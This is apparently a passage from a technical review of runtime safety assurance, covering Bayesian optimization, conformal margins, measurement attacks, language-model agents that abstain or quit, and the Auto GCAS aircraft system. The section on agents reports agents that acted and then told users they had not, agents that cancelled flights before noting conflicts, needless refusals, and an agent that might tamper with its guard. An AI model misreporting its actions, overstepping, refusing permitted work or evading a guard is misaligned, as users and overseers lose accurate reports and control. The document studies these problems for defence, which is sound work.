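SafeOpt's safety depends on the width of its confidence band. Calculating that width requires a limit on how irregular the function is, which engineers rarely know. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of instead set the width by a rule of thumb, such as two, three or four standard deviations.

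One experiment tested the two-standard-deviation rule on 100 random functions, with 10,000 sets of noisy measurements for each. On average, the band failed to contain the function for 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. The number varied greatly between functions, so an engineer would have learned little about the next machine from a few successful trials.

They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function and counted the runs that tried at least one unsafe setting.

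| How the researchers set the width | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Correct formula, irregularity limit set to a quarter of the true value | 1,338 |
| Correct formula, true irregularity limit | 0 |

The formula was supposed to allow at most 100 unsafe runs. The theorem was sound, but with the wrong limit the formula allowed 13 times as many. A very high limit can make the band so wide that the search finds no new safe settings. The obvious way to estimate the limit from data tends to give a value that is too low to be safe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* explains that the fitted curve is typically smoother than the true function, so measuring the curve's irregularity underestimates that of the function.

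The remedy that Fiedler and colleagues propose, called LoSBO, does not use the band for safety at all. It needs only a limit E on the measurement noise and a limit L on how steeply performance can change. If a trial at setting z gives a measured score y, then another setting x counts as safe when

y − E − L·|x − z| ≥ threshold.

The drone's score must stay above 0 and changes by at most 4 per unit of gain. If the drone scores 3 in a trial and the noise is at most 0.5, every gain within 0.625 of the gain used in that trial is safe. The band only determines which safe setting to try next, so a bad band makes the search slower but not more dangerous.

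The guarantee is then certain instead of probable, but only if E and L are right. Noise that follows a bell curve has no limit E. In their SafeOpt experiment, Fiedler and colleagues obtained L by measuring the slope of the true function and adding 10 per cent, but that measurement is impossible on a real machine. Estimating L from trials does not solve this, because those trials must already be safe. Still, an engineer probably knows more about how sensitive a machine is to its settings than about an abstract measure of irregularity.

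### Coverage lost when conditions change

A conformal margin can fail much more often than it was designed to when conditions change. In the earlier example, one drive in ten was wet, and the margin failed on 41 per cent of wet drives and 1 per cent of dry ones. In a rainy month when half the drives are wet, it fails on 21 per cent of all drives instead of 5 per cent, and the engineer cannot tell this from the calculation.

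The loss can be far larger with cameras. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, studied a network that estimates the position and orientation of a satellite from a single image. Spacecraft designers have hardly any labelled photographs from orbit, so they train such networks on computer-generated images. Dolgov used 28,000 of these for training and another 1,000 to calibrate regions that should contain the true orientation 90 per cent of the time. The regions achieved this rate on new computer-generated images. But on photographs of a physical model of the satellite, they contained the true orientation only 21 to 38 per cent of the time under diffuse light, and 9 to 15 per cent under a lamp that imitates direct sunlight.

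One of the best versions of the network had an average error of 18 degrees on synthetic images, 57 degrees under diffuse light and 84 degrees under the lamp. Random guessing gives an error of about 126 degrees. Dolgov chose a simple network, so better ones would make smaller errors. But a monitor that treated these regions as reliable would have missed most of the errors.

Two attempts to prepare for the change achieved little under the lamp. Dolgov added glare, blur and brightness changes to the training images to imitate harsh sunlight. When part of the pretrained network was also trained, this reduced errors under diffuse light but made no clear difference under the lamp. Updating the network's internal statistics with unlabelled photographs raised coverage under the lamp to between 11 and 20 per cent.

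### Restoring part of the coverage

If engineers know how much more or less common each kind of input will become, they can reweight their data to match. For the rainy month, each wet drive in the calibration set would count five times as much as before and each dry one a little over half as much. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the ratios of new to old frequency are hard to evaluate when inputs consist of many numbers, as images do. Reweighting also fails for conditions missing from the data, such as snow, because there are no examples to reweight.

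Engineers can instead assume a limit on the change and widen the margin to match. If no event becomes more than 4 percentage points more likely than during calibration, a margin calibrated for a 1 per cent risk still fails at most 5 per cent of the time. However, it needs at least 99 recorded scores, instead of the 19 needed to calibrate for a 5 per cent risk. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) reports tests in which only the version with such a correction reached the 80 per cent target after conditions changed. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) connects a widened margin to a safety override, which acts when the worst case within the margin would break a rule. These guarantees no longer apply if the change exceeds the assumed limit.

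*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) uses a related method, which assumes that errors change gradually from one state to the next. The loss of coverage is at most 2ε times the weighted average distance to the calibration points, where ε limits how fast the error distribution changes. If ε is 0.01 per m/s and the recorded drives were within 2 m/s of the present speed, coverage falls by at most 4 percentage points. If they were all 10 m/s away, it could fall by up to 20 points.

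Another option is to calibrate on data from the new conditions or an imitation of them. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) recalibrated an image classifier on unlabelled new images, using its own predictions as labels. This recovered some of the lost coverage but made the classifier's predictions less specific.

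In *SAFECAST* (2026), Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues added distracting objects to a robot's surroundings, reworded its instructions and ran it again. They used the new runs to train and calibrate a failure detector, which separated failures from successes better in all four comparisons. They measured detectors by the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. For one controller on a real robot, F1 rose from a low 0.41 to 0.54, but a rule that always predicts failure would have scored 0.73 because this controller failed so often.

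The methods so far set the margin before the machine starts. Adaptive conformal prediction corrects it during operation, using

δ_next = δ_now + γ(δ − e),

where δ is the target risk, δ_now is the risk level that sets the current margin, and e is 1 if the last prediction fell outside its margin and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10 per cent and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working level by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.1. Over time the two balance at one miss in ten predictions, however conditions change. The theorem puts the actual rate within about 9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps and within 1 point after 10,000.

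Because this is an average over time, the misses may all come when the rain starts. Starting from a level of 10 per cent, twelve misses in a row push the level below zero, and the margin then becomes infinite. At ten checks a second, that takes little more than a second, but a single miss may be enough to make a car crash. The method also needs feedback soon after each prediction on whether it was right. A robot can see where a pedestrian went, but, as Dolgov points out, a spacecraft in orbit has no outside source for its true orientation.

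Lin, Dutta and colleagues used the method to predict collisions for a small model car and a racing car. It reached its guaranteed coverage in unfamiliar conditions where the alternatives fell short. But its wider margins caused more false alarms, so the researchers kept training new predictors as conditions changed, which recovered some of the lost precision.

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot that had to cross a 10-metre square among eight pedestrians. When conditions changed, the adaptive method repeatedly produced infinite margins, so the planner could find no acceptable path. The robot reached its goal in 20 per cent of runs. Two other methods adjust the margin in small steps instead of adjusting the risk level. With either one, the robot always reached its goal, and in half the time. It collided with someone in 20 per cent of runs, compared with 10 per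 cent under the adaptive method, but there were too few runs to tell whether that difference is real.

Guo and colleagues do not assume that a safe fallback always exists. Their planner first checks the robot's preferred path, then a set of slower or turning paths, and finally braking. If none of them passes, the robot brakes anyway and the program records the event. The theorem counts these events:

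share of steps too close to a pedestrian ≤ δ + r + share with an untracked pedestrian + share with no certified action.

The limit is 10 per cent plus r when δ is 5 per cent, pedestrians are untracked on 2 per cent of steps and no action is certified on 3 per cent. The term r shrinks so slowly that, with its main constant set to 1, it is still 17 percentage points after 10,000 steps. Engineers can at least use the formula to see how much of the risk comes from the camera and how much from the lack of a safe option.

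Changing the margin can also invalidate the calibration. A car with a wider margin brakes earlier, so it reaches different states, where its sensor may make different errors. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this as another change in conditions, caused by the controller, and widens the margin further to allow for it.

### Measurements that someone has falsified

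Engineers can often measure the rate of accidental errors, but an attacker can choose the worst error at the worst moment. Al-Eryani (2026) asks in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* which measurements must be trustworthy for a monitor and fallback to work at all. The setting is a mobile phone network in which a learned controller balances load between cells. Some of the monitor's measurements come from phones, which an attacker may own.

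Suppose an attacker can falsify up to q measurements and there is no noise. The monitor should keep the primary controller in charge until the system leaves a chosen trigger region inside the recoverable region. Al-Eryani proves that such a monitor can guarantee safety if it could still determine the state after losing any 2q measurements. No such guarantee is possible if it could not and the attacker can steer the system into the states that the monitor cannot distinguish.

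The car example illustrates why the number is 2q. Suppose two sensors read 100 m and 88 m, and one may be false. The monitor cannot tell from the readings which one is false. With a third sensor, the two correct ones agree and the monitor can ignore the other. So the monitor needs three sensors to tolerate one false reading and five to tolerate two. Encrypting or signing the readings does not help if the attacker controls the device that produces them.

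The condition can be easier to meet if the monitor does not need the whole state. In a model network with six cells and eight measurements, the monitor could work out the load of every cell with at most one false measurement, but it could work out the total load with three. Engineers can also add measurements that outsiders cannot falsify, such as counters inside the base stations. With two of these counters, the network could tolerate at most two false measurements, and with three it could tolerate all six phone-based measurements being false at once. Two neighbouring counters did better than two that were far apart.

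If there are too few trustworthy measurements, the monitor can still act on the most dangerous state that fits the readings. In the car, it would assume 88 m and brake. In a simulated attack on the network, a monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred estimate never switched to the fallback, and the load deviation reached 53 times its limit. A monitor that assumed the most dangerous state switched at step 13, and the deviation peaked at 58 per cent of the limit. However, this approach lets the attacker trigger the fallback at will.

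These results depend on an accurate model of the network. Al-Eryani found that a model error of a fraction of a per cent could change the calculated number of tolerable false measurements by a factor of three. When measurements are noisy, the cautious monitor's guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

### Abstention as an attack or a pretext

Some attackers want the machine to stop. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes earlier work by Lorenz and others in which outsiders tampered with training data so that a classifier abstained on many inputs. Such an attack reduces service or overloads the people who handle the difficult cases. The damage depends on the fallback, since a car that slows down loses a few minutes, while one that stops in a tunnel blocks the traffic behind it.

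The owner of a system can also misuse abstention. A lender that wants to avoid certain applicants could have its model report low confidence for them and send them into a long manual review, without formally refusing a loan. Rabanser and colleagues showed that this is possible without making the model less accurate. In a test on credit data, they lowered the model's confidence for people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements. Accuracy for this group was 93.6 per cent before the change and 93.7 per cent after, so an audit of accuracy alone would not have detected the change.

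The defence compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. If a model's stated confidence is 60 per cent on a set of cases but it gets 94 per cent of them right, its uncertainty is not genuine, or at least its confidence needs correcting. An auditor runs this test on a set of reference cases. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, shows that the results come from the model the owner has committed to, without revealing the model. The proof took about 0.4 seconds per case for the credit model but more than five minutes per case for a model that estimates age from photographs.

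Models can be underconfident by accident, so failing the audit does not prove bad intent. A model that passes has been tested only on the kinds of people in the reference cases. As Rabanser and colleagues removed members of the targeted group from those cases, the manipulation became much harder to detect.

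## Experiments on language-model agents that may decline a task

A language model is a neural network that writes text. With access to tools such as email, a bank account or a file system, it becomes an agent that can act for its user. In this report's terms, the agent is the primary controller, its actions are tool calls and messages, and its fallback is to quit, refuse or ask a question.

Quitting is often a safer default for software than for machines. An unsent email does no damage, much like the drone at rest on the ground. But an agent that has cancelled a customer's flight and not yet booked another cannot quit safely, like the drone at fifty metres, because the customer would be left without a flight.

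The earlier proofs relied on a model of the dynamics and a separate monitor, and software agents usually lack both. No equation predicts what a colleague will do with a file sent by mistake, so engineers can seldom calculate a recoverable region. The language model itself often decides whether to stop, so the same flaw can affect both the proposed action and the check.

### Telling agents that they may quit

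*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents become safer if their instructions mention quitting. It ran 12 language models on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a test in which another language model simulates the tools. The users' requests were harmless but left out important information. In one example, the user wants to move all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

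Each model worked under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting, and the second allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit if every available action might do harm or if it needed more information to act safely, unless it could first get that information safely. In the Bitcoin example, the agent sent the money to the first address under the first set. Under the second, the agent noted the ambiguity in its reasoning but sent the money anyway. Under the third, it stopped and asked which address to use.

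A language model scored every run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The table compares the first and third sets of instructions for five of the models.

| Model | Safety, quitting not mentioned | Safety, told when to quit | Helpfulness, quitting not mentioned | Helpfulness, told when to quit | Runs in which it quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
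| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 8% |

Across the 12 models, the detailed instructions raised safety by an average of 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The option to quit without those instructions raised safety by 0.17.

That is a good result for one paragraph of instructions, but the test probably makes quitting look better than it is. A helpfulness score of 1 means the agent had only a small chance of doing what the user wanted, so quitting could not lower most models' scores by much. Every request had a gap in it, so the test cannot measure how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon a task it should finish. An agent that quit every task immediately would also get a perfect safety score.

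Claude 4 Sonnet may also have sometimes quit too late. If all of its quits had earned a 3 for safety, its other runs would have averaged only 0.2. Either those other runs were very risky, or the agent sometimes quit only after doing something dangerous.

### Quitting too late

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks to measure both how often agents act when they should decline and how often they decline when they should act. One task in each pair is sound. The other is the same except for one flaw that should make the agent decline, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two conflicting records. An agent passes a pair only if it does the first task and declines the second, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero.

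Of 17 models available in May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most pairs, at 59.5 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4 per cent. Gemini acted correctly on more of the sound tasks (90.5 per cent, against 76.5 per cent for Opus), but Opus declined more of the others (79.0 per cent, against 65.4 per cent). On average, the 17 models acted correctly on 80.6 per cent of the sound tasks and declined 59.1 per cent of the others. Within a pair, a model that completed the sound task was, if anything, slightly less likely to decline the other.

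In 2.6 per cent of the runs in which it should have declined, the agent took the action and then told the user that it had not. In another 17.8 per cent, the agent did no harm but did not tell the user that anything was wrong. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

In 74 per cent of the failures where the reason to stop emerged only during the task, the agent had already read that reason in a tool's output, so better sensing would not have prevented most of these errors. Agents were also no more careful when an action would change something. They declined 63 per cent of such tasks and 62 per cent of those that only required a report.

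The check in the Simplex architecture addresses this kind of mistake. Applied to the flight, it would confirm that a suitable seat exists before the agent cancels the old booking.

### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

Asking models questions without giving them tools is a simpler way to test whether they abstain when they should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that they should not answer definitively. One question gives the dose of a dog's medicine per kilogram and asks how much to give, but omits the dog's weight.

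Larger models hardly did better. The version of Llama with 405 billion parameters performed almost the same as the one with 8 billion. Training two models for step-by-step reasoning reduced their abstention by 24 per cent on average. More time to reason improved their accuracy on answerable questions, but their abstention stayed the same or got worse. Their written reasoning often contained doubts but ended in a confident answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards definite, correct answers.

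*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, yet still fail to abstain when it is not. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), six models that plan a robot's actions from images abstained on only 9 to 39 per cent of 6,069 unsuitable instructions. The researchers varied reasoning effort in one family of models, and greater effort lowered the abstention rate.

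A small amount of training may be enough to make a model abstain if it already has the information it needs to do so. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, tested this partly on questions from Kirichenko and colleagues. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, correctly abstained on 47 per cent of the unanswerable questions, and on 75 per cent when given a two-sentence instruction to abstain when necessary. Li and Gu then trained the model to behave the same way without the instruction, using a single question that asks for the cost of a phone call but omits the opening rate.

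After ten training steps, the model abstained on 86 per cent of the unanswerable questions. It also abstained needlessly on 3.2 per cent of the answerable ones, and its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 90.6 to 87.1 per cent. Training on the same question with the missing rate restored brought no improvement, so the improvement seems to have come from the missing information. However, the model learned almost nothing from two intricate puzzles that also lacked information.

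### Acting only if every possible world is safe

Even with better training, the model that proposes an action also decides whether to take it. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) puts a separate check between the agent and its tools.

Suppose an agent has stored notes that a folder holds temporary files and that a certain address should receive a message once they are deleted. Both notes may be right. But the folder may now hold shared results, which would make deleting the files unsafe, or an attacker may have planted the address, which would make sending the message unsafe. The agent is therefore not yet allowed to do either, but it can look up who owns the folder. If the answer rules out shared results, it may delete the files.

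The method has four steps:

1. List the possible worlds that differ in whether some action is safe.
2. Remove those that contradict firm evidence or fit the rest of the evidence too badly. Conformal prediction sets the cut-off so that the true world stays on the list with probability at least 1 − α.
3. Allow an action only if it is safe in every remaining world.
4. Otherwise, run the harmless check most likely to remove the worlds that block an action. If no check is worth running, wait, ask a person or give up.

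The proposition is that the probability of an unsafe action is at most α. If the true world is on the list, any allowed action is safe, so an allowed action can be unsafe only if the true world is missing from the list.

Step 2 can only keep worlds that step 1 has proposed. If step 1 leaves out the true world with probability β, the limit becomes

β + (1 − β)α ≤ α + β.

With α = 5 per cent and β = 10 per cent, that is 14.5 per cent. Better calibration lowers α but not β.

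Akewar and Ranjan tested the rule in a simulator without a language model. Each task had three to six possible worlds, and α was 5 per cent.

| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| SafeCommit with up to two checks | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

The checks more than doubled the number of completed tasks with almost no loss of safety. But the simulated checks were always correct, and the researchers specified by hand which actions were safe in which world.

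When the researchers left the true world off the list in about 10 per cent of tasks, unsafe actions rose to 10.1 per cent. The agent still never used its fallback, because the remaining worlds all supported the same wrong action and it had no sign that one was missing. These figures imply that a missing world led to an unsafe action about three-quarters of the time.

The limit also applies to each action separately. If each action carries a 5 per cent risk, the union bound on the total risk reaches 100 per cent at 20 actions and so guarantees nothing.

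### Stopping partway through an answer

A model can also abandon its reasoning before it reaches an answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) let the model decide whether to stop at every token, which is a word or part of a word. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and stopping earns a fixed reward r in between. If V is the chance that the current attempt will end in a correct answer, continuing earns V on average, so the model should stop as soon as V < r. This rule applies Chow's rule for abstaining at each token.

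If V is known exactly, the rule never earns less on average than finishing every answer or deciding once before the first token. It can earn less than a rule that decides at a fixed later point, because an attempt that looks hopeless early may recover.

In practice, a small network estimates V from the model's internal activity. Phi-3, a small model, answered 16 per cent of competition mathematics questions correctly. When the rule made it abandon 90 per cent of them, it answered 64 per cent of the rest correctly, compared with 34 per cent for the best method that decided at a fixed point whether to abandon a question.

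For every 1,000 questions, that means 64 correct and 36 wrong answers instead of 160 correct and 840 wrong. By the scoring above, the exchange is worthwhile if r is more than about 0.11, as it could be if a person or a stronger model can take over the abandoned questions.

Stopping is harmless here because unfinished reasoning changes nothing outside the computer. It might not be harmless for an agent that uses tools while it reasons, since the value of stopping would depend on what the agent had already done. Davidov and colleagues suggest letting r vary with the state, but they keep it fixed in their experiments.

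### A guard with a pessimistic estimate of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guard that keeps many theories about how the world works and gives each a probability based on the data. For every proposed action, the guard multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm that theory predicts, then selects the theory with the largest product. It blocks the action if the selected theory's predicted chance of harm is above a limit.

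Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Probability | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 0.006 |
| B | 30% | 20% | 0.060 |
| C | 10% | 50% | 0.050 |

The average predicted chance of harm is 11.6 per cent, so a guard that compared the average with a 15 per cent limit would allow the action. The proposed guard uses theory B's prediction of 20 per cent, so it blocks the action.

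The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list and that the observations are independent draws from one source. After enough data, the guard's estimate is then never below the true chance of harm, because the true theory eventually becomes the most probable one. The theory the guard picks is no more probable than the true theory, but its probability multiplied by its predicted harm is at least as large, so it must predict at least as much harm.

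Before that point the estimate can be too low. If theory C is true, the real chance of harm is 50 per cent, not 20. The theorem does not give the amount of data needed, although one can work out rates under further assumptions. Bengio and colleagues also derive limits for observations that depend on one another, but these limits hold only with a stated probability. All these results require the true theory to have a probability above zero from the start, which is the same weakness as β in SafeCommit. Computers can only approximate the probabilities of so many theories.

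### Safety filters for conversations

*Human-AI Safety* applies the idea of a safe set to conversations. The state is the language model's internal representation of the conversation, the control inputs are the model's messages, and the disturbances are the person's replies and actions.

Suppose a child asks how to make popcorn, and the model's proposed answer is to put the corn in a bowl and microwave it. The message breaks no rule, but the child might pick a metal bowl. A filter that looks ahead would catch this and change the message to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

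The calculation resembles Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The model chooses the message that keeps the conversation furthest from harm, while an imagined opponent chooses the worst reply a person might plausibly give. Since no grid could hold all possible conversations, the proposal is to train the two sides against each other as neural networks.

Designers would still have to decide which user replies are plausible. The filter would block too much if they allowed any reply, since almost any advice could then end badly, but it would miss dangers to a child if they assumed that every user was a sensible adult. The evidence so far is anecdotal. When asked whether a similar popcorn conversation could have led to harm, GPT-4 answered that the bowl might not be microwave-safe. *Human-AI Safety* acknowledges that learned components will probably allow only statistical assurances, which leave room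 for rare disasters.

### Deciding what counts as harm

Whether a message is harmful is open to disagreement, unlike whether a car has hit a wall. The conversation filter guarantees only that the system avoids states the system itself classifies as failures. If the system does not recognise that a remark would hurt a particular user, the guarantee does not cover that remark.

*Human-AI Safety* suggests combining four sources: rules fixed by designers, common sense learned from text, direct feedback such as a user's mention of an allergy, and inference from a user's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues would let the theories differ on the meaning of "harm" too, so that a strict interpretation can block an action if it is plausible enough. They leave open how to collect the data about harm. They also describe how an agent could tamper with the guard by seeking out states where harm occurs but is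 not recorded.

Akewar and Ranjan's method checks a deletion using only the facts that affect whether the deletion is safe, such as who owns the folder and whether anyone can restore the files. This seems feasible for file operations and bank transfers, which involve fairly few such facts, but it is much harder for advice.

### Needless refusals

Cautious estimates also block safe actions, and a model that often abstains is not necessarily good at choosing when to abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and let them abstain. When the correct answer was among the choices, ChatGPT Astra abstained 63 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never did. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. Some of the abstentions were probably justified, since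 a model should abstain if it does not know which of the choices is correct. But abstention rates differed far more between models than they did between questions with and without the correct answer.

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a fixed pattern to the internal activity of Llama 3.1 made it abstain on 98 per cent of answerable questions, compared with 3 per cent for a random pattern.

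As with alarms for rare hazards, needless abstentions can outnumber correct ones when most requests are sound, even if the rate of needless abstention is low. If 20 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, then at the rates Li and Gu measured after training, the model would abstain correctly about 17 times and needlessly about 31 times. Before training, it would have abstained correctly about 9 times and never needlessly.

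One reply is that an agent should look for more information before giving up, as SafeCommit does. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that future agents choose between asking a question, requesting permission and quitting. Benchmarks do not yet score that choice properly. Liu and colleagues, for instance, count both a question and a refusal as declining, although a needless question may take the user a few seconds to answer, while a needless refusal leaves the whole task undone.

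## The service record of automatic recovery in aircraft and reactors

Most of the experiments so far took place in simulators or laboratories. But F-16 fighters have had an automatic fallback in ordinary service since 2014, and nuclear reactors have had one for decades.

### How Auto GCAS decides when to act

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The F-16 had six warning systems before Auto GCAS. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that none had changed the accident rate. Warnings do not help an unconscious pilot, and many came so early that pilots ignored them or switched the systems off.

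Auto GCAS works as follows:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights.
2. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation locate the aircraft on the map, and the software draws a profile of the highest points ahead.
3. The software continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery manoeuvre began now.
4. As that path gets close to the profile, chevrons converge on the pilot's display and a warning sounds.
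5. If the path is about to touch the profile, the computer rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5g and then returns control.

The pilot can override the automatic recovery manoeuvre or pull harder. The first pilot the system saved pulled 7g and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone.

A fixed minimum height suits only one kind of dive, though it would be simpler. Suppose a jet flies at 200 m/s and pulls up at 5g. Gravity cancels roughly one of the five, so the jet follows an arc with a radius of about 200²/(4 × 9.8), or 1,020 m. It loses about 15 m before levelling out from a 10-degree dive and about 510 m from a 60-degree dive, not counting the height lost while it rolls. A trigger at 510 m would interrupt every low pass, while one at 15 m would be too low to save a jet in a steep dive. The F-22 programme nevertheless chose a preset height and kept only the recovery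 manoeuvre.

### Why it acts so late

The designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last although it is the purpose of the system. If the order were reversed, the system would pull up whenever it could not rule out a collision, even underneath another aircraft, and pilots would switch it off.

To find out when an automatic recovery system would impede pilots, Burns's team had pilots dive at the ground from many angles. The pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, so the team set the system to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. An attentive pilot will already have pulled up by then, so the system hardly ever interferes.

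At 650 knots, a jet travels between 80 and 270 m in that time, which leaves little room for error. The team could use such a small margin only because the map and the predicted path were accurate. In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. For dives like those the test pilots flew, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1 in 560.

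Lyons, Ho and colleagues, in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, found that test pilots' trust in the system depended on several factors, including the effort to eliminate nuisance activations. Operational pilots seem to have accepted the system too. A writer for Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, interviewed current and former F-16 pilots and had yet to meet one who disliked it.

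### The recovery of May 2016

Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 5 May 2016 as the date of an incident involving a foreign student training in an F-16 over Arizona. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the student passed out in a turn of nearly 9g, and the turn became a dive that took the jet from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude, altitude". The instructor, watching from another aircraft, three times radioed an order to recover, as the jet passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet.

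Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call. Fighter Sweep reports that the jet was then at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, a distance it would have covered in about three seconds at its earlier speed. The student regained consciousness during the pull-up and pulled harder on the stick.

Neither the cockpit voice nor the instructor could have saved this pilot, because both relied on the pilot to respond. This is also one of the few cases where we can be nearly certain what would have happened without the fallback.

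### Thirteen pilots and twelve aircraft

Automatic ground collision avoidance has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the most recent count, given by Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, and reported on 2 December in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel will soon fit the system to its own F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and is probably older.

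*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025), citing a 2021 source, reports that no aircraft with Auto GCAS had flown into the ground under control. The system had saved eleven pilots by then. Eleven successes without a failure would still be compatible with a true failure rate of almost one in four. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from such crashes, but the service record is much too short to confirm that figure.

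"Under control" also excludes engine failures and mid-air collisions, which Auto GCAS was never meant to handle. Two F-16 pilots died in the last two months of 2014, as the Air Force was starting to install the system. A pilot whom the system saved soon afterwards wrote that both deaths might have been preventable. But one of the two had become disoriented while approaching a base, and Auto GCAS must not activate during landing, so it might not have helped him.

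Most of Auto GCAS's saves are probably real because it acts so late. A pilot with half a second left to react would probably have crashed. A system that acted ten seconds earlier could have recorded hundreds of "saves" in which the pilot would have recovered anyway.

A count of saves, however, leaves out needless pull-ups and cases in which a pilot had switched the system off. It also does not show whether pilots fly lower because they trust the computer to recover the aircraft. Answering that would require accident rates per flight hour for similar pilots on similar missions, with and without the system.

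### A version for small aeroplanes

Small private aircraft crash far more often than airliners, and Hook and colleagues cite an estimate that automatic ground avoidance could save about 110 lives a year in the United States. They tested NASA software tuned for the Cessna 172, a popular four-seater, and measured protection and nuisance separately. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the evaluation, but the findings are not FAA policy.

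A Cessna is slow enough to turn away from a hill, so the software checks three manoeuvres: a climb straight ahead, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. It leaves the pilot in control as long as any of them would work, and carries out the last workable one just before it would be too late.

The researchers simulated 64,493 flights over 2,500 square miles of southern California, half of it mountainous. One autopilot flew the aeroplane towards the ground, and another took over when the software triggered a recovery. The software triggered 49,804 recoveries, of which 771 ended in a crash, a protection rate of 98.45 per cent.

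| Manoeuvre | Times used | Protection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing right turn | 41,869 | 98.8% |
| Climbing left turn | 7,337 | 96.6% |
| Straight climb | 598 | 97.7% |

The researchers had excluded any starting point from which the software called for an immediate recovery, so every flight began in a region the software classified as recoverable. At least one assumption of the switching proof must therefore have been false in each of the 771 crashes. Many of the crashes happened in steep terrain and near stalling speed, where the aeroplane can barely climb. The predicted path was also sometimes wrong. In a separate test with a 30-knot wind, the sideways error in the path predicted for a left turn was up to 200 feet larger than the researchers considered acceptable.

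To test for unnecessary interventions, the team used position reports, which aircraft broadcast about once a second, from real Cessna 172 flights around Van Nuys airport, near Los Angeles, between January and April 2021. They reconstructed each aeroplane's bank and climb angles from these reports and checked when the software would have intervened. Since these flights had not ended in a collision, nearly every intervention would have been unnecessary.

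The software would have intervened at least once in 34 per cent of 8,241 flight segments. It would have activated 6,757 times in 3,377 hours, or about twice an hour. At that rate, a pilot who flew 100 hours a year would have the software take the controls about 200 times.

Most of these activations occurred near runways, often while pilots practised landing and taking off again without stopping. The software already ignored the ground inside a rectangle around each known runway. This had reduced activations for the March flights from 3,482 to 1,819, but many of the rest occurred just outside the rectangles. Larger rectangles would remove more false alarms but would also remove protection for a pilot who descends too early on the approach.

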